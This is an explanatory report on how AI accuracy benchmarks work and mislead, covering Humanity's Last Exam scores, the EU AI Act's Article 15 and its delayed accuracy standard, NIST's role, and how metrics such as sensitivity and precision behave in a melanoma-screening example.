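# Benchmarks and measurement methods for AI accuracy: what standard-setters are asked to develop and why benchmarks can mislead

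## How a benchmark produces an accuracy score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, resemble school exams. The model answers a few hundred or a few thousand questions, a program compares its replies with the correct answers, and the percentage of correct replies becomes the model's score. Developers quote these scores when they release a model. The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for the accuracy of AI systems, and the United States gives similar work to its standards institute, NIST.

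Benchmarks exist because nobody can test a system on every input it may receive. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as proxies for that impossible test, samples of cases similar enough to real use that performance on the sample predicts performance elsewhere. Running a benchmark usually costs far less than a trial with real users. Other teams can repeat the benchmark, and readers can compare the results because every system gets the same questions.

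Benchmarking took hold in AI research in the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA had funded years of AI research that fell far short of its promises, and it wanted a way to tell whether the field was progressing. Under its Common Task Framework, researchers worked on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and their systems were scored on data they had not seen. A 1987 DARPA speech-recognition benchmark showed that the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped dry up funding, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In 2012 a neural network beat all its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, and money and researchers moved to neural networks. Machine-learning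 researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark.

### From a named ability to a published rank

Suppose a team wants to know how well language models understand income tax. It first names the ability it wants to measure, which is knowledge of the income-tax rules that apply to private individuals. Psychologists call this a construct, a trait that a test-maker wants to measure but nobody can observe directly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of AI systems.

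The team then collects 200 questions. One is how much tax a person owes, given their salary, rental income and pension payments. Another is whether a nurse may deduct the cost of a uniform. A tax adviser writes the correct answer to each question, and these answers form the answer key.

Next the team sets the test conditions. It writes a prompt, the instruction sent to the model with every question, and decides whether the model may use a calculator or search the web, how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. These settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on its index of nine benchmarks at several "effort" levels, which control how much computation the model uses per task. The model scored 35 at the lowest level and 58 at the highest, where each task cost about ten times as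 much.

The model returns 200 replies, and a grader marks each one against the key. The grader may be a person, a simple program or a second language model. Grading can require judgment. If the key has "1,240" and the model wrote "roughly €1,240.00", the grader must decide whether the two agree. In this case the grader accepts 172 replies and rejects 28.

A metric, the formula that turns marked answers into a number, does the rest. The team uses accuracy in the statistical sense, the share of all outputs that are correct. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, accuracy is simply the average mark:

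accuracy = (number of correct answers) ÷ (number of items) = 172 ÷ 200 = 0.86, or 86%

Finally, the team publishes the result on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score. The model one place lower answered 168 questions correctly, four fewer, and scored 84%.

Some leaderboards average several benchmarks into one figure, so their publishers must also decide how much each benchmark counts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the choices behind its own index. The company puts 1,000 exam questions to each model once and has a language model grade the answers. It runs a set of 66 computer tasks three times and grades them with automatic pass-or-fail tests. The exam questions and the computer tasks each count for 10% of the index, and a set of 91 office tasks counts for 15%. A publisher with other priorities could weight the same results differently and rank the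 models in a different order.

The model might not score exactly 172 if the team repeated the test, because language models often answer the same question differently on different runs. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result, so scores of 172, 171 and 173 on three runs would be reliable. Measurement uncertainty is the doubt that remains about a result, usually expressed as a range around it ("86%, give or take a few points"). The rules for calculating that range come from metrology, the science of measurement.

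A reliable score can still mislead. If all 200 questions concern people on a salary, the test will still return much the same score every time, but it will reveal very little about how well a model knows the rules for landlords or the self-employed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns more generally that a benchmark can produce consistent scores while covering too little of the ability in question. Such a benchmark lacks validity, meaning that it does not measure what its makers say it measures.

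### What people conclude from 86%

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the logic of benchmarking as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M and a set of assumptions A together justify an inference I. For a given measurement, a stronger conclusion requires more assumptions. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) takes a similar approach, borrowed from the educational-testing scholar Michael Kane. It lays out the interpretation of a score as a chain of inferences and asks what evidence supports each one.

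The most modest conclusion from the tax test is that the model answered 172 of these 200 questions correctly under these conditions. This is its benchmark accuracy. Even this conclusion requires trusting the answer key and the grader. If the adviser got six of the 200 answers in the key wrong, the true count could be anywhere from 166 to 178.

Most readers want more than a report, and take the 86% to mean that the model would get about 86% of *similar* questions right. The name for this is generalized accuracy, the expected performance on the wider population of items like those in the benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the step:

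1. The test questions are independent of the model, so that, for instance, nobody used them to train it.
2. The questions are independent random draws from one and the same population.
3. There are enough of them for the average on the test to come close to the average in the population.

By the law of large numbers, the average of a random sample approaches the population average as the sample grows. A limited dependence between the model and the test doesn't necessarily invalidate the inference, but it can widen the margin of error, so the test may need more questions. But if the team copied its 200 items from an archive of old exam papers that the model had read in training, the 86% could largely reflect memorization.

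A newspaper might report the same result as "AI understands income tax". This is a claim about the construct, and random sampling cannot justify it. The claim assumes that the questions cover the ability and that the model used that ability to answer them. Neural networks often get the right answers by other means. Nguyen recalls image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, because they had learned to rely on the background. A tax test could mislead in the same way if the correct multiple-choice option were usually the longest. A model that relied on this pattern would do equally well on a thousand more questions by the same writers, so the claim about similar questions would hold even though the model did not understand income tax.

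The conclusion with the most money at stake is that a tax office could let the model answer letters from the public. A reader who draws it assumes that the work resembles the test and that the share of correct answers is what matters at work. But real letters leave out facts that a good official asks for, and the rules change from year to year. A wrong answer about a penalty may also cost someone far more than a wrong answer about a uniform, yet both count as one mark out of 200. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test conditions, and the team could find evidence of it only by checking how the model performs on actual letters. Such evidence is scarce. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% covered technical performance, 30% included an evaluation centred on the people involved, and only 15%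 did both.

Evidence for one of these conclusions does not necessarily support the next. Another 2,000 questions of the same kind would give the team a much more precise estimate of accuracy on similar questions, but the tax office would be about as uncertain as before.

### Saturation and the case of Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark is useful for comparison only while models score differently on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the differences between the best models are too small to tell apart from noise and their scores are close to the highest the test seems to allow. If the best models bunch together at a low score, the paper calls this stagnation instead, since a new kind of model may pull ahead. The study examined the top five models on each of 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of the benchmarks saturated, with higher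 rates among the older ones. Keeping the questions secret made little difference, but the evidence is thin because only four of the 60 had private test sets. Benchmarks curated by experts lasted longer.

Saturation is not always a defect, because on a valid test it means that the task is solved. The best methods now read the handwritten digits of MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, with about 99.87% accuracy. But a saturated test can no longer help anyone choose between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its index in September 2026 for this reason.

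Humanity's Last Exam was built as a hard test for AI models, but it quickly became much easier for them. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI created it because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older benchmark of academic questions. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions, with a $500,000 prize fund to attract good ones. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed to answer it correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter, and two rounds of expert review then produced a public set of 2,500 questions. The organisers kept a further set private to check for models that had been fitted too closely to the public one.

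When Phan and colleagues ran the finished exam in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 answered 8.0% of the full set correctly and the older GPT-4o answered 2.7%. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, scored 13.4%, but only on the questions without images. The researchers acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design, because the filter had removed questions that the models of the time could answer. Since the remaining questions were not a random sample, o1's score does not estimate how well it would do on experts' questions in general.

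The same paper called it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Progress on the public leaderboard was somewhat slower, and *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper from February, puts the top score there at about 38%. Progress then sped up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the new model 74.2%.

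The 8% and the 74.2% come from different test conditions. In 2025 the models answered from a fixed prompt, and o3-mini graded them. Claude Fable 5.2 had tools and ran at its highest effort setting. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results (also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*) reports a score of 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% when the model could search the web and run code. If tools help Fable 5.2 by a similar amount, they account for roughly 8 of the 66 points gained since early 2025, and most of the rest probably reflects better models and more computation per question. Refusals also complicate the scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on the exam in outside testing although it had refused 9% of the questions.

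Under Akhtar and colleagues' definition, the exam is not yet saturated, because the leading models' scores are still far apart. In Anthropic's table, where the models had tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. The exam's makers have also issued a refined version of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis switched to in October 2026. On that version and without tools, the same two models scored 68% and 64%, a gap of four points instead of more than ten.

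## What laws and governments ask standard-setters to develop

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main accuracy requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or marking exams. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside inspection before sale. Software that looks for tumours in MRI scans is a typical example. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

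### Accuracy in Article 15

Article 15 contains the accuracy rules, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* reproduces the current text. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness here means a system keeps working despite errors, faults or odd inputs.

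The paragraph specifies no metric or minimum score. *Recital 74* (European Commission), one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, gives some guidance on the word "appropriate" by tying the level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications and advertises it as "95% accurate". Its instructions must explain to the employer what the 95% measures, such as the share of all applications that the software sorted correctly or the share of good candidates that it found. The recital also urges providers to present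 this information clearly and without misleading statements.

Providers must give the authorities more detail than they must give their customers. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in their legal and technical study *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) that the technical documentation must list the metrics, justify them for the system in question, and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people.

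But paragraph 3 does not make competing companies use the same test. Two vendors could each declare 95% accuracy, one after testing on applications for warehouse jobs and the other on applications for hospital jobs, and an employer could not tell which product was better. Common benchmarks, the subject of paragraph 2, would help.

### What "encourage, as appropriate" obliges the Commission to do

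Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies that address the technical side of measuring accuracy, robustness and other relevant aspects of performance. The Commission must cooperate with relevant stakeholders and organisations, "such as metrology and benchmarking authorities".

"Shall" makes this a legal duty, so the Commission cannot ignore the subject. But the duty is light, because the Commission can encourage benchmarks by funding research or hosting a workshop, and need not build, approve or publish one itself. "As appropriate" lets it judge where and when a benchmark would be useful. The paragraph sets no deadline or budget and does not name the body that should do the work.

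Paragraph 2 places no duty on providers. If the Commission helped create a benchmark for recruitment software, Article 15 would not oblige anyone to run it, and a good score would not by itself prove compliance with the Act. Paragraph 2 also covers only how to measure performance, not how much is enough, so even a complete set of benchmarks would leave the word "appropriate" in paragraph 1 undefined.

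The mention of metrology comes from an analogy with weights and measures. Recital 74 cites two EU directives on legal metrology, the body of law that keeps commercial measurements accurate. One covers weighing instruments such as shop scales, and the other measuring instruments such as electricity meters and taximeters. A shop scale measures a quantity with an agreed unit, and the law limits the error in its reading, but there is no such unit for the quality of a ranking of job applicants. Under the recital, the Commission should also collaborate with international partners who work on metrology and measurement indicators for AI.

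National metrology institutes exist, such as Germany's PTB and France's LNE. "Benchmarking authorities" are harder to identify, because the Act does not define the term and few countries have a public body whose main job is to benchmark AI.

In a 2026 conference paper, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing the benchmarks mentioned in paragraph 2, or what form they would take. They also found no adopted standards, guidelines or court rulings that clarified what an "appropriate level of accuracy" is.

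### The request for a standard on accuracy

The Act relies mainly on another instrument, the harmonised standard. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC. Experts from industry, research, civil society and public authorities then draft the standard in a joint committee called JTC 21, and national standards bodies comment on it in a public enquiry. If the Commission finds that the finished standard meets the request, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, if a provider follows the standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show compliance another way.

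The Commission made its first AI request, known as M/593, in May 2023, before the Act was final, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. The Council of the EU gives April 2025 as the request's original deadline. In June 2025 the Commission issued a new version, M/613, to match the final text of the Act. CEN and CENELEC call M/613 an amendment, but in law the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repealed and replaced the old request. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks later.

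The request covers ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. On accuracy, the standard must ensure an appropriate level and require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels. Providers must consider the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where justified, the standard should also set out tools and metrics for particular kinds of AI systems, according to their purpose.

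The request also defines "accuracy" as how capable a system is of performing the task it was designed for. The Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which it treats as one of several possible metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a skin-cancer app with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never detected it could score about as well, even though it would be useless by the request's definition.

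The request also defines the "state of the art" as what practitioners already accept as good practice, which does not necessarily include the latest research. This limits how ambitious the standard can be. The definition is sensible for mature products but harder to apply to AI evaluation, where researchers still disagree about basic methods. In a Substack post on the standards, Adam Leon Smith gave this as one reason for the delays, noting that the regulator was asking for standards in areas with no state of the art.

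### Where the accuracy draft went

JTC 21 first planned to cover accuracy in the AI trustworthiness framework, numbered prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). According to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, the framework was meant to meet five of the ten requests: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Part 2, prEN 18229-2, covered both accuracy and robustness. The German standards institute, DIN, opened an entry for Part 2 in May 2025, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

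In early 2026 this draft seemed close to public enquiry. The committee circulated a revised version in December 2025 and discussed the remaining objections on 28 and 30 January. The final working-group version was about to go to the Commission, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

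The committee then divided the framework into smaller parts. In March it was planning a third part on transparency and human oversight, as the Serbian register entry *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS) shows. The committee narrowed Part 1 to logging, and CEN and CENELEC sent it to enquiry in May. In July the Luxembourg government's *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026) listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, with none devoted to accuracy or robustness.

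Both returned as new projects on 4 August 2026. DIN gives that starting date for "Part 4: Accuracy" (prEN 18229-4) and "Part 5: Robustness", and lists no draft of either. The accuracy project therefore began about eleven months after the deadline for the finished standard.

The old number, prEN 18229-2, can now mislead people. DIN still lists a draft under that number, dated January 2027, with the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a document about transparency. StandICT.eu lists the same number as "Transparency". A company that orders part 2 to learn about the accuracy rules will probably receive the wrong document.

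Little is public about what part 4 will require. According to StandICT.eu, it will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for organisations that put AI systems on the market, and will not be specific to any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues write that the earlier combined draft was meant to explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document. Part 4 may keep much of that text, but outsiders cannot check because ongoing drafts are confidential.

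The delay affects the whole programme. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the final vote. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

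One standard, EN 18286, has completed the process and become the first harmonised standard under the Act. It covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures by which a company keeps its AI systems in line with the Act. It failed to win enough support in its public enquiry, which closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but the standards bodies revised and published it. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's reference in the Official Journal in October. Providers can use the standard to show that they have a sound testing process, but it does not specify which accuracy metric to use.

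### International standards for testing AI

JTC 21 can also adopt work from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC if it fits the Act. The most relevant document for accuracy is ISO/IEC TS 4213 of 2022, a technical specification on measuring how well machine-learning systems classify things, such as emails as spam or ordinary mail. It describes common metrics and how to calculate and report them. Its successor, ISO/IEC 4213, is still under development and, according to Portail Qualité's list, will also cover regression (predicting a number, such as a house price), clustering and recommendation.

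ISO/IEC 23282 defines methods for evaluating systems that process human language and gives guidance on choosing the methods, carrying them out and interpreting the results. A European draft, prEN 18281, is similar but covers computer vision. These two projects come closest to the task-specific tools and metrics in the Commission's request. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing more generally.

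Newer projects go further towards certification. In February 2026 ETUC reported a ballot on ISO/IEC 26582, which would set rules for assessing an AI system's "functional correctness", a term close to what the AI Act means by accuracy. ISO had also approved project 26200, on evaluating large language models. But an international standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only after CEN and CENELEC adopt it as a European standard and the Commission publishes its reference.

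### Should a standard set the pass mark?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to be procedural. A procedural standard for recruitment software might require the provider to choose a metric, record why it was chosen, test on representative applications and set a threshold that reflects the risks. A standard with a pass mark might instead require the software to reject no more than 5% of qualified applicants.

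There is a good case for a procedural standard. The accuracy standard has to cover exam marking and medical scans, and no single threshold would make sense for both. Even within one field, experts often disagree about how many errors are acceptable, and a fixed number could soon be out of date. An inspector can check whether a company followed the prescribed steps without first settling those disagreements. A standards committee also probably should not decide how many sick people a scanner may miss, since its members are unelected. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that European standardisation usually avoids hard questions of value.

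They object that under a procedural standard, the provider will still have to answer those questions. The study identifies four choices that shape any accuracy figure, from the selection of metrics to the threshold. A provider has a commercial interest in making each choice in its own favour, and in most cases it may assess its own compliance without an outside inspector. It could follow every step of the standard, document a weak threshold carefully and sell a poor product until a market authority objected.

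In its request, the Commission calls harmonised standards "performance-based" and asks for criteria that others can verify objectively. But it also allows specifications based on processes, and it accepts that a standard cannot always account for every intended purpose. At a minimum, it asks for a range of technical options that manufacturers can assess for their own systems.

A procedural standard would do less harm if it came with common tests. A shared set of job applications and a fixed scoring rule would let employers compare recruitment tools, even if nobody had set a pass mark. Regulators could also see whether a provider's threshold was unusually low for its field. Article 15(2) asks the Commission to encourage this sort of work, so the apparent lack of progress matters more than the paragraph's mild wording might suggest.

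### The new dates

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The regulation's recitals cite the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

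The Omnibus changed the rules around Article 15 but not its wording, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. For AI in certain regulated products, the Commission can now limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where the product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The accuracy of some medical software, for example, might then fall under medical-device law instead of Article 15. Under another new provision, systems that meet certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as compliant with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but not with the accuracy part.

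The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", so that manufacturers can comply with the AI Act and their product laws together. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a broader reform that would cut the average time for making a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", which are fallback technical rules for when standards are not ready.

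### Validity rules for general-purpose models

Article 15 does not apply to general-purpose models as such, but the Act lets the Commission use benchmarks, among other criteria, to decide which of these models pose "systemic risk". The developers of those that do must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out what this involves. Signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did so, while Meta declined. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to rigorous evaluations with three properties:

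- Internal validity means that the results are scientifically sound within the test itself. Developers should, for example, use large enough samples and keep the test data out of training.
- External validity means that the results also hold outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them.

These rules concern evaluations of severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, not how well a model ranks job applications. Still, they describe good measurement more explicitly than Article 15 does. The standardisation request requires providers to measure accuracy "reliably" and to validate their metrics, but its section on accuracy does not mention external validity or reproducibility.

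### The American approach

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 15. Instead, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires NIST, a non-regulatory agency within the Department of Commerce, to advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI and to support technical standards for trustworthy systems. Congress also required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it published in 2023. The law permits but does not require NIST to support research and voluntary standards on subjects that include benchmarks for accuracy, so NIST has about as much freedom over benchmarks as the EU left the Commission.

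NIST has tested face-recognition software from companies around the world for more than two decades, so it had experience to build on. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images they have not seen and publishes the error rates. No law requires developers to take part, but buyers can compare products on the same test. This testing would be an obvious model for an EU "benchmarking authority".

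The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added more specific requests. It called on NIST and other science agencies to support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models, and on NIST to publish guidelines that help federal agencies test AI for their own purposes. It also recommended meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could share what they had learned about evaluation, and investment in testbeds, where developers can try out AI systems in secure, realistic settings. These recommendations are addressed to the government and do not bind companies.

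Much of this work fell to a centre within NIST that the Biden administration announced in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. Its mandate was to develop guidelines and voluntary standards with industry, evaluate models for capabilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking, and assess foreign AI systems. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

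NIST is also trying to speed up the writing of standards, since committees may need years to reach agreement. In its "zero draft" project, NIST writes a preliminary text, collects public comments and gives the result to a standards organisation as a starting point. In July 2025 it published an outline for a zero draft on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and it took comments until September. The outline describes a general standard, with shared concepts and advice on planning tests, that more specialised standards could build on. A zero draft has no legal force, and the standards organisation can rewrite it. NIST has also issued separate guidance on running automated benchmarks (NIST AI 800-2) and on the statistical analysis of their results (NIST AI 800-3).

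Governments also compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This network of evaluation institutes was founded in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members run joint tests and publish shared advice, but the network cannot impose standards.

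### What was asked for and what exists

| Request | Force | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness (Article 15(2)) | The Commission must encourage them "as appropriate" | Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain in 2026 whether any were under way |
| European standard on accuracy (M/593, then M/613) | Due by 31 August 2025; voluntary for providers | Project since August 2026, no draft in DIN's entry |
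| Metrics for particular kinds of AI systems (same request) | Only "where justified" | Projects on language and computer vision |
| Accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use (Article 15(3)) | Binding on providers | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Valid and reproducible evaluations of general-purpose models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) | Voluntary commitment | Criteria published in July 2025 |
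| US benchmarks for accuracy (2020 Act) | NIST may support them | Long-running face-recognition tests; general guidance on benchmarks |
| US standard on testing and evaluation (TEVV) | Voluntary | Outline of a zero draft, July 2025 |

The next deadline in Europe is 28 February 2027, when the Commission's standardisation request expires. That is less than seven months after the accuracy project began. If the standard is not ready by then, the Commission will have to extend the request, issue a new one or write common specifications itself. Providers of Annex III systems must comply with the accuracy rules from 2 December 2027, even if the standard is still not ready. Without a harmonised standard, they would have to choose their own metrics and thresholds and defend them to the authorities.

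## Choosing the metric and the pass mark

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe four decisions for a provider that has to choose its own metrics and thresholds: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. Each is a technical step, but mathematics alone cannot settle it because it also involves a judgment about which errors matter most. Their running example is software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer that often spreads and kills if doctors find it late.

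### Two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong

A detector that answers yes or no can produce four outcomes:

| | Person has melanoma | Person is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector answers yes | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Detector answers no | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Suppose a health service screens 100,000 people, of whom 200 have melanoma. The detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it finds 90% of people with melanoma, and 90% specificity, meaning it clears 90% of people without it. It therefore finds 180 melanomas and misses 20. It clears 89,820 people without melanoma and wrongly flags 9,980.

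The next table compares this detector with a program that always answers "no". The last column shows the same detector's results on a test set of 500 people with melanoma and 500 healthy people.

| Metric | Formula | Detector, 100,000 people | Always "no", 100,000 people | Detector, 500 ill and 500 healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all | 90% | 99.8% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% | 90% |
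| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 1.8% | No alarms | 90% |
| Negative predictive value | TN ÷ (TN + FN) | 99.98% | 99.8% | 90% |
| F1 | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) | 3.5% | 0% | 90% |
| Cost-weighted error, if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm | (FP + 100 × FN) ÷ all | 0.12 | 0.20 | 5.05 |

Accuracy can be a misleading metric when the condition being detected is rare. If 0.2% of cases are melanoma, a program that always answers "no" is 99.8% accurate but never finds a melanoma. On the same cases, a detector that is 90% accurate is right in under 2% of its alarms.

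The skin-cancer app that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention was also advertised as 99.8% accurate. Their source is a news story whose headline gave this as the accuracy "in ruling out cancer", so the number was probably a negative predictive value, the share of "no" answers that are right. MedPath's *FDA approves DermaSensor first AI-powered skin cancer detection device for primary care* gives a negative predictive value of 99.8% for melanoma for DERM, a skin-cancer tool used in the British health service. Always answering "no" would achieve the same figure in the general population. DERM's figure is more impressive because cancer is far more common among its patients. It has found more than 15,500 skin cancers among some 165,000 of them. A buyer could not work any of this out from the phrase "99.8% accurate".

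### How the mix of cases changes the score

On the balanced test set, the detector raises 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are right. In the general population, under 2% of the same detector's alarms are right, because healthy people outnumber patients by 499 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces thousands of false alarms.

Sensitivity stays the same because it depends only on the people who are ill, and specificity because it depends only on the healthy. Precision and F1 use both groups, so they change with the share of people who are ill, which doctors call the prevalence. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can calculate the precision it should expect:

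precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Accuracy usually changes too, and stayed at 90% here only because sensitivity and specificity were equal. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity would be 82.5% accurate on the balanced set and about 70% accurate in the population.

Trials of DermaSensor show the same effect in practice. This handheld device shines light on a skin lesion and gives a result of either "investigate further" or "monitor". In the main trial, primary-care doctors used it on 1,579 suspicious lesions, of which 224 (14.2%) were cancer. Its sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity 20.7% (HCPLive, 2025). An "investigate further" result raised the chance of cancer only from 14.2% to 16.6%. A "monitor" result was more informative, lowering the chance from 14.2% to 3.4%.

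Sensitivity and specificity can still change with the kind of cases in the test. The main trial used lesions that doctors had found worrying enough to biopsy. In another study, patients had raised the concerns, usually because a lesion was new or changing, and the specificity was 60.7%, according to Healio's *DermaSensor device aids primary care clinicians with identifying skin cancer* (2024). The specificity probably differed because harmless lesions that worry a doctor look more like cancer than those that worry a patient. A developer could therefore raise a device's measured specificity by filling the test set with obviously harmless moles.

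### How many false alarms is one melanoma worth?

Accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that using accuracy in criminal sentencing would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no systems at two of the conferences.

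The alternative is to weight each type of error by how bad it is, though testing cannot determine the right weights. Compared with always answering "no", the detector finds 180 more melanomas and raises 9,980 false alarms, or about 55 for each melanoma found. The detector is the better choice if missing a melanoma is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but the service would do better without it if a miss is only nine times as bad.

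Doctors often express this ratio as a probability above which they would act. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common rule is to perform more extensive surgery when that probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The researchers' colleagues asked clinicians in several countries for their threshold, and the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a clinician accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, more than twelve times the 1.5 accepted at 40%.

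With such a threshold *t*, a hospital can calculate a model's net benefit:

net benefit = (TP ÷ all) − (FP ÷ all) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Decision curve analysis plots this value over a range of thresholds and compares it with two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), a model counts as clinically useful only at the thresholds where it beats both. Because the plot covers a range of thresholds, doctors don't have to agree on one exact ratio.

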